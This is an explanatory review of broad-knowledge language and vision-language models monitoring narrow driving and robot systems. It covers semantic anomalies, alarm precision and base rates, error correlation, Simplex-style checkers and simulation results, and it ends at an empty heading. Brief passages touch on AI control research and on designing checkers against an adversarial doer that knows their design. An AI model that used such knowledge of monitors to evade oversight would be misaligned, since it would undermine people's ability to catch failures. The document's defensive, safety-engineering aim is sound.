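# Broad-knowledge AI models as monitors of narrow expert systems

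## A broad model watching a narrow expert system

Many AI systems do only one task, such as steering a car, moving a robot arm or reading a brain scan. They can beat much larger general-purpose models at that task, but they also make mistakes that anyone with ordinary knowledge of the world could easily avoid. Since at least 2023, robotics researchers have been testing a remedy in which a model with broad knowledge, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, monitors the narrow system and raises an alarm when something looks wrong.

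The standard example comes from a highway in June 2021. A Tesla Model 3 was travelling at about 80 miles an hour under Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when its dashboard display showed a stream of traffic lights, apparently coming out of the back of the truck ahead. The driver posted a video, then a second one explaining it. The truck was carrying traffic lights, three of them according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun Video Game*. The lights were off, and Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* noted that the car never seemed to brake for them. But *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) lists the case among Autopilot "disengagements", where the system hands control back to the driver.

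Elhafsi and colleagues argue that the detections were correct, since the objects were traffic lights. This is more persuasive than the AI Incident Database's *Incident 533*, which classifies the case as misidentification. The display did show the wrong number of lights, probably because the software assumes that traffic lights are stationary and so registers a moving one as a series of new ones, but no single component had clearly failed. In a different case, described by Business Insider, a Tesla slowed down because it mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign. A better sign detector would fix that error, but behind the truck, a better detector would only have reported the traffic lights with more confidence. The system lacked the knowledge that trucks carry goods and that traffic lights carried as freight don't direct traffic.

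So a system can be skilled at a task without knowing much about the world, and vice versa. A *specialist* is an AI system built for one task, which it does better than the model watching it. A *generalist* is a model with wide knowledge from broad training data but less skill at the specialist's task. A *monitor* is any system that watches another and can raise an alarm, whether or not it can also intervene. The truck is an example of a *semantic anomaly*, a situation in which familiar things appear in an unusual combination that changes what they mean. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) describes such anomalies as "individually recognizable objects in contextually unusual configurations".

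Newer cars still have related trouble. In November 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Cones and a raised hand override the normal meaning of an open lane or a green light. The parallel is loose, though, because regulators faulted the cars for "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which could describe an ordinary detection failure (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

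### Why the two kinds of model know different things

Engineers often train a robot's policy, the network that turns camera images and joint positions into movements, by imitation. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a method in which human operators demonstrate tasks such as folding clothes or making coffee, and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the operators' actions. Demonstrations are slow to collect. The roughly 130,000 used for RT-1, an early policy of this sort, took 13 robots and 17 months, according to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026). Other policies learn by trial and error in a simulator, guided by a score instead of demonstrations. A racing drone trained largely this way has beaten human world champions. Either way, the network learns only the distinctions in its training data. Elhafsi and colleagues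 point out that BDD100K, a common collection of driving images, does not separate working traffic lights from lights that a driver should disregard. Demonstrations also have gaps because they mostly show success. In *Spotter*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped two current robot policies at a failed grasp and gave them three more attempts, but the policies repaired fewer than one failure in ten.

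A large language model is a network trained on text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across billions of examples. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text. *LoopVL* (2026) describes a research VLM built in a common order. Its developers first trained a language model on 75 billion tokens of text, then trained only the link between it and an existing image encoder, and finally trained the language model and the link together. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes another VLM trained on a typical mix of data, with 250 billion tokens from sources such as web pages, books and academic papers, and 75 billion from images and accompanying text, much of it from the web. None of this training is designed to teach the model about freight, but people write about trucks, road works and broken signals, and a network that predicts their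 sentences well has to capture something of how these things are related.

Web data contains no record of forces or contact, as He and Xu note. In their survey of 232 works, they find that knowledge from web training carries over to robots best in recognising objects, connecting language to things and breaking a task into steps, and worst in dynamics, contact and low-level control.

The two recipes now overlap, because many robot policies begin as VLMs. Developers train a finished VLM further on robot demonstrations to produce a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which outputs movements. If the VLM's broad knowledge survived this step, a separate monitor might be redundant. Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*. They turned 1,720 two-choice questions into simulated tabletop episodes in which a robot answers by placing a cube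 on one of two pictures. OpenVLA, one of the best-known VLA models, scored 46% on traffic questions and 52% on questions about living things, where guessing gives 50%. The VLM it was built from scored 76% and 82%. The gap was much smaller on colours, where OpenVLA scored 89% and the VLM 96%.

That comparison is imperfect, since the VLM replied in words while the robot had to move something. The robot models also retained some knowledge that their movements did not reflect, since simple classifiers could recover the right answer to several other types of question from the models' middle layers. Developers can also avoid at least part of the loss. Magma, whose developers mixed vision-language data into the robot training, scored 80% on traffic and 77% on living things. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports the same contrast, with severe forgetting after training on robot data alone and much better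 retention after mixed training. The case for a separate generalist is therefore weaker where developers preserve what the specialist knew. If the specialist and monitor are built from similar VLMs, they may also get the same case wrong in the same way, and this *shared error* raises no alarm.

### What the monitor receives, when it judges, and what an alarm does

The simplest monitor receives only information about the scene. Elhafsi and colleagues built one in which an object detector writes a list of the objects in each camera image, and a language model reasons through the list for anything that might cause the car to make a mistake. The monitor has no access to the car's internal processes, so it can flag a strange scene but cannot detect whether this particular car is about to mishandle it.

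That limitation matters because a car can respond to the same strange scene correctly or incorrectly. For example, it should drive past a picture of a stop sign on a billboard rather than brake for it. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, therefore also give the monitor the car's action. Their VLM first gets video that stops before the outcome and predicts whether a driver should continue, slow, stop or wait. It then gets a description of how the car actually moved and checks whether this matches the prediction.

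Other monitors use the specialist's internal state or its raw outputs. Many robot policies predict a short run of movements, carry out the first few and then predict again, so successive predictions overlap in time. One of Agia's monitors measures how much the overlapping predictions disagree and treats strong disagreement as a sign of erratic behaviour. This takes no knowledge of the world, but it misses a robot that steadily does the wrong thing, so Agia runs it beside a VLM that checks from video whether the robot is making progress. *Component-level detectors*, which also belong in this family, check whether one part of a system, such as its object recogniser, is uncertain or is receiving unfamiliar data. They suit cases like the Burger King sign better than cases like the truck. In medicine, a monitor may also be able to compare a scan-reading system's finding with a radiologist's report.

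Whether a monitor works can depend on the input it receives. Li and colleagues asked VLMs to rank possible continuations of a robot's movement just after a failed grasp, and gave them only the images from around that moment. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest general models of 2026, ranked a successful continuation above an unsuccessful one 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Li and colleagues concluded that the model needed the history of the episode, and their own monitor receives that history along with the robot's sensor readings and commands.

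Designers must also decide when the monitor judges. Judging before the specialist acts can prevent harm but requires a forecast, while judging afterwards lets the monitor inspect the outcome, when it may be too late to change it. Much depends on *latency*, the time the monitor takes to reach a verdict after receiving its input. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, got a VLM to answer in about half a second, so that it could run alongside a car's controls. A variant of the monitor by Adejumo and colleagues took a median of 47 seconds per clip. At the speed of the Tesla behind the truck, a car covers about 18 metres in half a second and 1.7 kilometres in 47 seconds. A late verdict is less of a problem for a robot arm, which can often go back to where it was before the mistake, though this doesn't help if the object has already fallen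 off the table.

The monitor's alarm can add a line to a log, call a person or trigger a *fallback*, a safe action such as stopping or landing elsewhere. A false alarm does almost no harm if it only adds a log entry, but a false emergency stop on a highway may cause the accident the monitor was meant to prevent. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with a stage before the fallback. A fast detector flags anything unlike the robot's past experience. The robot then keeps to paths from which it can still reach safety or carry on as planned, while a slower language model works out whether the anomaly is dangerous.

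Detecting failures may achieve very little on its own. Li and colleagues gave their robot policies a perfect failure detector in simulation and had the arm back off and try again after each alarm. The success rate stayed about the same as with no monitor. When a vision-language model planned the repair, given one worked example, the success rate rose by 5.6 percentage points for one policy and 7.5 for the other.

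### Counting hits and false alarms

Adejumo and colleagues tested their monitor on 235 computer-generated driving clips. The car did the wrong thing for the scene in 110 clips and behaved properly in the other 125.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's action wrong for the scene | 85 | 25 | 110 |
| Car's action right for the scene | 15 | 110 | 125 |
| Total | 100 | 135 | 235 |

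*Recall* is the share of real failures that set off an alarm, 85 of 110, or 77%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal cases that set one off, 15 of 125, or 12%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are real failures, 85 of 100, or 85%. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are failures, 110 of 235, or 47%. The base rate is much lower in real driving, where anomalies are so rare that the researchers had to generate them. Precision falls as failures become rarer, even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

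A simpler version of the monitor, in which the same VLM gave a verdict straight from the video, caught 59 of the failures and raised 9 false alarms. Whether 26 more catches justify 6 more false alarms depends on how much harm a missed failure or a false alarm does. A single recall figure can also hide large differences between types of error. In one variant of the two-step monitor, annotators marked by hand where the first stretch of video should end. This variant caught 65 of 70 needless reactions to harmless things but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are the more dangerous errors.

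Published rates also depend on what counts as one case. Agia scores whole robot trials, so a single warning during a successful trial makes the whole trial a false alarm. Elhafsi and colleagues count one detection for the whole time an anomaly stays in view, but count false alarms at every check, twice a second. Two monitors with the same published false-alarm rate could therefore interrupt their machines at very different rates.

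### Neither system is better at everything

Research on *AI control*, which tries to keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is working against its overseers, often uses a weaker general model to check a stronger general model. The stronger model presumably has most of the checker's knowledge, so the checker must be useful for some other reason, for instance that it is more trustworthy or that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. A generalist monitoring a specialist would be worse at the specialist's task, but it has knowledge that the specialist lacks.

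Li and colleagues report results that fit this picture from 150 simulated episodes of two-armed robot tasks. The robot policy alone succeeded in 48%. When Qwen, an open general model, led and used the policy as a tool, success fell to 42%. When the policy led and Qwen monitored it, success rose to 53%. A gain of five points is only seven or eight episodes, so this is suggestive at best. The pattern also depends on the general model. With GPT-6 Astra, success was 56% whether the general model led or monitored, but a successful episode took 72 seconds when it monitored and 155 when it led. "Neither is better at everything" describes a particular pair of systems in a particular year, and it may stop being true as general models improve.

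Different kinds of evidence bear on whether such a monitor is useful. Theory can show when a less skilled monitor could add anything, given its error rates and the base rate, but it cannot supply those numbers. Simulation can measure error rates on anomalies that researchers stage, including the truck, but not how often such anomalies occur on real roads. Experiments with a time limit test whether the verdict arrives soon enough to be used. Benchmarks built from recorded robot trials let researchers test many monitors on the same failures. Recordings cannot show whether acting on an alarm would have improved the outcome, so testing that requires replay experiments.

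Hospitals and driverless-car fleets provide observations of failures and false alarms in actual use, usually without a controlled comparison. Measurements of the mistakes that models share indicate how independent the monitor's second opinion is. Experiments with large skill gaps test how far a monitor can fall behind the system it watches before its verdicts stop being useful, which is the most important question for AI control.

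## Theory: what a less skilled monitor can add

A generalist that does a task worse than a specialist can still catch some of the specialist's mistakes, provided the two don't fail on the same cases. Basic probability is enough to calculate how many mistakes it catches and how many false alarms it raises.

### How often both are wrong

Suppose a specialist and a generalist answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether the lane ahead is clear. The specialist is wrong in a share p₁ of cases and the generalist in a share p₂. When both are wrong, they give the same answer, so comparing their answers does not reveal the error.

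Independent errors would coincide in a share p₁p₂ of cases. Real errors tend to cluster, and the correlation coefficient ρ measures by how much. It is the covariance of the two errors divided by the product of their standard deviations. For yes-or-no events, the covariance is the share of cases in which both occur, minus p₁p₂. An event of probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to pairs of language models:

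share of cases both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1−p₁)) · √(p₂(1−p₂))

Suppose the specialist errs in 1% of cases and the generalist in 20%. In 10,000 cases, the specialist makes 100 mistakes. If the two systems' errors are independent, the generalist catches 80 of those mistakes, even though it is wrong twenty times as often as the specialist. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.1, the second term of the formula adds about 0.004 to the probability that both are wrong, and the generalist misses about 60 of the 100 mistakes instead of 20.

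For this pair, ρ cannot exceed about 0.20, because two systems can't share more mistakes than the more accurate one makes. A correlation of 0.1, which would count as weak in most fields, is therefore about half the maximum. At the maximum, the generalist repeats all 100 of the expert's mistakes and catches none. Because of this limit, Gorbett and colleagues also express each correlation as a fraction of its maximum. They found correlations averaging about 0.25 between language models judging the same claims. The formula is too pessimistic for questions with many possible wrong answers, since two systems can then both be wrong and still disagree.

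Long before language models existed, engineers built safety systems from two separately written programs, hoping that the programs would fail independently. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) recounts experiments showing that the programs' errors were correlated, because some cases are harder than others for any program.

Suppose, for example, that 2% of scenes are foggy. The specialist errs in 40% of foggy scenes and 0.2% of clear ones, while the generalist errs in 70% of foggy scenes and 19% of clear ones. Their overall error rates are still about 1% and 20%, and their errors are independent within each kind of scene. Over all scenes, though, fog alone gives their errors a correlation of 0.1, which is enough for the generalist to miss 60% of the specialist's mistakes.

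The case for a generalist monitor depends on the opposite pattern, in which the generalist is unusually reliable where the specialist is wrong. This happens if the specialist mostly fails on scenes like the truck full of traffic lights and general knowledge makes those scenes easy. A generalist that got only 5% of those cases wrong would catch 95 of the specialist's 100 mistakes, and the two models' errors would have a slightly negative correlation of about −0.04. We can't determine from probability theory whether a given specialist fails mostly in fog or mostly behind unusual trucks.

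### Why the monitor should not redo the task

The generalist catches 80 of the specialist's 100 mistakes, but if their errors are independent, it also disagrees with the specialist in 1,980 cases where the generalist is wrong. So the specialist is wrong in only about 4% of their disagreements.

| Correlation ρ | Specialist's mistakes caught, out of 100 | Disagreements in which the generalist is wrong | Share of disagreements that reveal a specialist's mistake |
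|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 100 | 2,000 | 4.8% |
| 0 | 80 | 1,980 | 3.9% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 1,940 | 2.0% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1,900 | 0% |

Lower correlation between the two systems' errors barely helps. If both systems are wrong in a share s of cases, the specialist alone is wrong in p₁ − s and the generalist alone in p₂ − s. Subtracting s from both rates doesn't change which is larger, so in a yes-or-no disagreement the less accurate system is always more likely to be wrong. A car that always deferred to the generalist would have the generalist's 20% error rate.

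These are averages, and the generalist may be better in some situations. If the specialist erred in 40% of scenes with roadworks and the generalist in 20%, with independent errors, the specialist would be wrong in 73% of their disagreements there. Second-guessing the specialist in those scenes would then reduce errors, but only if something could reliably recognise them.

It makes more sense to give the monitor a different question from the expert's. It can judge whether the scene or the outcome makes sense instead of working out the steering angle again. For instance, it can judge whether traffic lights on the back of a truck direct traffic, or whether the shirt on the table is folded. Its recall and false-alarm rate then no longer depend on how well it could steer or fold. This fits the small gain that Li and colleagues saw when Qwen monitored a robot policy instead of leading it. The drawback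 is that such a monitor probably won't notice that the car is 20 centimetres too far to the left.

Aircraft engineers have reached a similar conclusion. Littlewood and Rushby argue that checking a critical software component against its own requirements achieves little, because the software usually meets them and the faults are often in the requirements themselves. They recommend monitoring properties more directly tied to the safety of the whole aircraft.

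Their example is an Airbus A340 that was flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 when two of its engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers shared responsibility for pumping fuel between tanks, and the healthier one took over. It computed the right commands, but a fault kept it from sending them. A cruder device monitored the fuel levels and could issue a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both pumping computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since a working pumping computer had more sensor data and could judge fuel levels better. If so, they had the cruder monitor ignored because it was less skilled, even though its simple check was the one needed that day. The investigators recommended that the cruder device always be able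 to trigger the warning.

### Rare failures and false alarms

A monitor with its own question has a recall r and a false-alarm rate f. If failures occur at a base rate b, then a share r·b of all cases are failures with an alarm, and a share f·(1−b) are normal cases with an alarm. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is therefore

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1−b))

Suppose the monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of normal cases. If the specialist fails in 1 case in 100, about 15% of alarms are real, which is already much better than second-guessing. But a specialist that is fit for the road should fail far less often. If it fails in 1 case in 10,000, a million cases contain 100 failures and 999,900 normal cases. The monitor then raises 90 real alarms and 49,995 false ones, so only about one alarm in 560 is real.

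Adejumo and colleagues' monitor has a recall of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 12%. At the same base rate, about one in 1,550 of its alarms would be correct, compared with 85% on the test clips.

Better recall hardly changes this. A monitor that caught every failure, with the same 5% false-alarm rate, would still be right in only one alarm in 500. For half of all alarms to be real, f·(1−b) has to equal r·b. With a recall of 90%, this requires a false-alarm rate of 0.009%, or one false alarm in about 11,000 normal cases, which is less than 1/500 of the 5% rate.

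Computer security researchers met this problem early. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical small computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from intruders. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to the alarms at that point. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) reports that more than two decades later, most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions at 1 in 1,000.

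Driving may be harder still, because a monitor that checks the scene twice a second makes 7,200 checks an hour. A false-alarm rate of 5% per check would mean 360 false alarms an hour. Even a rate of 0.009% would mean about two every three hours.

One remedy is to have another stage review the alarms. If its errors are independent of those of earlier stages, each stage multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by r/f, which is 18 for the monitor above. With two such stages, one alarm in 32 would be real, and with four, 91% would be. However, each added stage also misses some real failures, so two stages catch 81 failures in 100 and four catch only 66.

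The gain depends on how independent the two stages' errors are. If the reviewing stage repeated half of the original false alarms, only one alarm in about 310 would be real, and if it repeated them all, there would be no gain. Sending the same images to the same VLM again could easily repeat the mistake. The two-stage system of Sinha and colleagues is more promising, because its fast detector looks for unfamiliar observations and its language model checks for danger. The two stages should therefore make different errors, though both might still react to the same harmless oddity.

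If any look at a scene can set off the alarm, repeated looks raise the chance of a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) accordingly defines a false alarm as a flag at any step of a safe sequence. With independent errors at 5% per look, 64% of safe sequences of 20 looks would be flagged at least once. A designer could require two looks in a row to agree, which would cut the rate from 5% to 0.25% if the errors were independent. But they probably aren't, because the camera sees almost the same scene half a second later, and whatever caused the first error is probably still in it.

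### Checkers that are simple and verified

Safety engineers already use monitors that are far less capable than the systems they watch. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fainted during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system called Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the case to introduce *run-time assurance*, in which a monitor watches a system in operation and overrides it when necessary to keep it safe. Auto GCAS couldn't fly a mission. On the F-16 it has one recovery manoeuvre, which it performs when the manoeuvre's predicted path comes too close to the terrain on its map.

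The developers of the collision-avoidance system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues write that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. In a study of the system, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. To avoid needless interventions, the developers required the system to wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a collision, when an alert pilot would already have pulled up. This delay removes most causes of false alarms, but the system must then predict collisions quickly and accurately.

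The *Simplex architecture* is a general form of this idea. An advanced controller, which may contain neural networks that nobody can verify, normally runs the machine. Engineers prove that a simpler backup controller can keep the machine safe if it takes over in any state within a certain region. The monitor hands control to the backup before the machine leaves that region. For a car heading towards a wall at speed v, with brakes that can slow it at a rate a, the region contains every position more than v²/(2a) from the wall. The monitor can check this without any information about why the car is heading there. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex main controller alongside a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747.

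*Doer/checker* designs divide the work similarly. A doer proposes actions, and a checker blocks dangerous ones. Driverless cars often add a fallback channel that brings the car to a state of minimal risk (Salako and Muhammad, 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*). *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) proposes a test for such designs, in which engineers imagine that the doer knows the full design and is trying to cause as much harm as possible. If it could succeed, the doer needs the same rigorous engineering as the checker. Research on AI control starts from nearly the same assumption.

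Simplicity also makes it possible to calculate an upper limit on the probability that the whole system fails. Littlewood and Rushby consider a complex channel that fails with probability p_A when the system needs it, and a simple channel that has probability p_B of containing any relevant fault. Whether the simple channel has a fault is fixed, so a case that is difficult for the complex channel doesn't make a fault more likely. Even if a faulty simple channel fails every time the complex one does, the whole system fails with probability at most p_A × p_B. If p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, and 1 in 100,000 is added for causes common to both channels, the limit is about 2 in 100,000.

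This multiplication isn't valid for two channels that both make mistakes. A large VLM certainly makes some mistakes, so its p_B is 1 and the bound is just p_A, the specialist's own failure rate. The generalist may catch most of the failures, but this method can't guarantee that it will catch any.

### The generalist as an extra layer

A verified checker has blind spots, though. Jackson and colleagues say a monitor should be verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when it must) and sensitive (it prevents accidents across a wide range of conditions). They argue that a conventional monitor for a driverless car can't be all three, and give the example of a laser scanner in snow. A simple monitor that counts every reflection as an obstacle will brake for snowflakes, but one that ignores scattered reflections may also ignore a motorcycle. Software good enough to tell snow from a motorcycle is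 probably too complex to verify.

A generalist monitor is not verifiable, but it may be tolerant and sensitive in situations for which nobody has written a rule. The braking formula would have detected nothing wrong behind the truck carrying traffic lights, and it has no term for a police officer's raised hand. Koopman and colleagues point out that when a checker covers only some aspects of safety, the designers are implicitly trusting the doer with the rest. A generalist could help with those remaining aspects, and Jackson and colleagues accept that unverified monitors can be useful as long as nobody treats them as sufficient.

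Their own remedy, certified control, requires the main system to submit evidence with each action, such as a set of laser readings showing that the path is clear. A small verified program then checks the evidence. The idea is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. But engineers must decide in advance what counts as evidence, and it is hard to see what evidence could prove that some traffic lights are only cargo.

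The engineering objection to generalist monitors is about trust. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) would let large general models assist engineers, for instance by drafting rules for a monitor, but would require an independent check of every rule before use. At runtime, they want a Simplex design whose monitor tests explicit conditions, so that engineers can trace an alarm to the failed assumption. They reject the free-standing anomaly detector as a template for this monitor.

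The classical rules can be relaxed somewhat. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that even the backup controller can be an unverified neural network if checks during operation vet its commands. The proof depends on those checks, so engineers still need a part they can trust.

The objection is convincing against replacing a verified checker with a generalist, but much weaker against adding a generalist alongside the checker that can only trigger the existing fallback. If the generalist misses a failure, the machine is no worse off than before, provided that nobody has loosened the other safeguards because they were relying on it. The generalist must not be able to cancel the verified checker's alarms, even to reduce false ones. Koopman and colleagues warn against letting an unverified component override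 a checker in this way.

False alarms remain the main drawback. Littlewood and Rushby point out that an added safety channel prevents harm only on the rare occasions when the system needs it, while its false alarms can occur at any time. A needless emergency stop is dangerous, and Jackson and colleagues consider even a handover to a human driver problematic, because people's attention fades when they have nothing to do. A generalist monitor is therefore easiest to justify where the response to an alarm is mild, such as slowing down a little or asking a remote operator to look.

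### The numbers that theory leaves open

All of these results depend on error rates, correlations and base rates that are difficult to measure. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a log of 50,000 decisions by a car's safety monitor, with two false alarms and two missed hazards. If the log recorded only the total number of errors, an assessor couldn't distinguish this monitor from one that missed four hazards. They show that even assessors who try to use such coarse data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

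An intervention also makes it harder to tell whether it was necessary. If the car brakes and nothing happens, there may have been no danger, or the braking may have prevented a crash. Researchers then have to estimate what would have happened without the braking, usually with a simulation that depends on its own assumptions.

Confirming a very low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor meets the 0.009% rate calculated above, a tester would need about 33,000 independent normal cases with no false alarms. Adejumo and colleagues had 125 normal clips. A test of that size can show that a monitor recognises semantic anomalies, but it provides almost no information about the monitor's precision on real roads.

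## Simulation experiments on semantic anomalies

Semantic anomalies, such as a truck carrying traffic lights, are too rare to wait for, so researchers create them. Most measured error rates for generalist monitors on these anomalies come from scenes built in a simulator or generated with a video model.

### A language model that reads a list of objects

Elhafsi and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2023. They recreated the truck carrying a traffic light and the picture of a stop sign on a billboard in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Of their 69 test drives, 20 went past ordinary stop signs or traffic lights, 16 went past a stop sign pictured on a billboard or poster, 18 went near a truck carrying a traffic light, and 15 went past something odd in the next lane, such as an elephant or a boat.

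The specialist was a simple hand-written program that followed a route, stopped for any stop sign its object detector reported and obeyed any traffic light. It could not distinguish a working signal from a picture of one or from one carried as cargo, and every staged anomaly made the car stop somewhere dangerous, such as on a freeway. The experiment could therefore test whether a monitor recognises the cause of a failure, but not how often a real driving system would fail.

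The monitor checked the scene twice a second. It used OWL-ViT, an object detector that can search an image for any phrase, to compare the camera image with a list of phrases pairing objects with places, such as "near the road". It turned the matches into a short text description and put this in a prompt that told the language model to act as the car's fault monitor and gave it a worked example. For each object, the model had to say whether it is common on the road, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. In the example, a cyclist on the pavement is normal, but a pedestrian with a bright green balloon is an anomaly because the car might mistake the balloon for a green light. The model then classified the whole scene as normal or anomalous.

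The language model was text-davinci-003, a text-only model that OpenAI released in late 2022. It is several generations old, so its error rates are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The monitor caught 46 of the 50 anomalies, a recall of 92%. It recognised all 15 strange objects, 15 of the 16 pictures of stop signs and 16 of the 19 cases of traffic lights carried as cargo. It also raised false alarms in 22% of 1,585 normal observations, which at two checks a second is about 26 false alarms a minute. Ordinary working traffic lights caused the most trouble, with false alarms in 46% of checks.

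Most of these errors came from the object detector. OWL-ViT was trained on real photographs, and in CARLA's artificial light it sometimes labelled a real stop sign as an image on a billboard. When the researchers replaced its output with correct descriptions from the simulator, the same language model caught all 50 anomalies and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%. Even a 2022 model therefore had enough general knowledge to recognise these scenes, but it could reason only about the detector's output.

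Some mistakes came from the language model itself. It once dismissed a stop sign on a billboard because a car ought to recognise and obey stop signs, and it once flagged a building by the road because it might block the view. Listing the same objects in a different order reversed both verdicts. The model's explanations also tended to copy the reasoning in the worked example.

### Semantic and component-level detectors catch different failures

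Elhafsi and colleagues compared their monitor with two component-level detectors attached to an object recogniser. SCOD estimates how uncertain the recogniser is about its own output. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the recogniser's internal representation of an image is from its representations of images from normal drives. The researchers set each detector's alarm threshold so that 5% of observations in the normal drives would exceed it.

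They then used only the ordinary drives to test which monitors detected the recogniser's mistakes, such as mislabelling an object. For this test they loosened the two detectors' thresholds until the false-alarm rate was roughly 50%.

| Monitor | Semantic anomalies caught | False alarms in that test | Perception errors caught | False alarms in that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 9% | 42% |
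| SCOD (uncertainty) | 30% | 7% | 80% | 46% |
| Mahalanobis (unfamiliar appearance) | 48% | 21% | 39% | 55% |

The language model did worse than chance on perception errors, flagging only 9% of the scenes that the recogniser had misread but 42% of those it had read correctly. If the car's recogniser overlooks a parked van, for example, the language model still receives a plausible list of objects from a different detector, and the list contains no sign of the mistake. SCOD's 80% came with false alarms in almost half of the normal cases, but it was the only one of the three that flagged misread scenes more often than correctly read ones.

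The comparison on semantic anomalies somewhat favors the language model, because SCOD had a third of the language model's false-alarm rate and would have caught more anomalies with a looser threshold. The Mahalanobis detector is a fairer comparison because it raised false alarms about as often as the language model. It caught about half as many anomalies.

Some hits may also have been luck, because one alarm at any time while an anomaly was in view counted as a hit. In the drives with anomalies, the language model's false-alarm rate was 12%. A monitor that flagged 12% of checks at random would catch 72% of anomalies that stayed in view for ten checks. Luck probably contributed much less than this, because the Mahalanobis detector caught fewer than half of the anomalies in the same drives even though it raised false alarms in 37% of checks.

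Some of the component-level detectors' successes were due to the simulator's artwork. SCOD caught 63% of the cases of a truck carrying traffic lights, probably because the truck was a model of Tesla's Cybertruck, which the car's perception system often failed to detect. The Mahalanobis detector caught 67% of the strange objects, which looked like cartoons. With more realistic artwork, the gap between the language model and the two detectors might have been wider.

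The two kinds of monitor are therefore better seen as complementary. A car that ran both would cover more kinds of failure, but it would also have the false alarms of both.

### Strange scenes that the robot can handle

Elhafsi and colleagues also tested their method on CLIPort, a policy trained by imitation to control a robot arm from written instructions. The simulated arm had to put blocks of one colour into a bowl of another colour. In 250 episodes, the researchers added a neutral object, such as a honey dipper. In another 250, they added an object that resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head when the blocks were purple. The language model read a description of the table and judged whether the robot might mistake the extra object for a block or a bowl.

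The language model flagged 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the neutral objects, which is close to human judgement. A conventional detector for unfamiliar images flagged 51% and 24%. Some of the language model's misses came from the wording of the descriptions. For example, it missed the risk in a light brown hat beside an orange bowl because the names of the colours are different.

However, the language model was almost useless as a predictor of failure. With a lookalike on the table, the model flagged 113 of the 136 episodes in which the robot failed, but also 103 of the 114 in which the robot succeeded. Over all 500 episodes with an extra object, it flagged 130 of 250 failures and 125 of 250 successes.

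There are two reasons for this. The robot often succeeded despite the lookalike, so a warning that correctly flagged the object was still a false alarm about failure. The robot also failed in about 30% of episodes with no extra object, sometimes by repeatedly reaching for an empty part of the table, which no description of the objects could have predicted. The driving experiment avoided both problems because its car failed at every staged anomaly.

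A monitor that watches what the robot does can catch some of these unexplained failures. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2024) paired a VLM that judges the robot's progress from video with a statistical check for erratic movement. Together the two caught 18% more failures than either did alone. As in the driving experiment, broad knowledge covered one kind of failure and a narrow measurement covered another.

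### Newer models that judge only the scene

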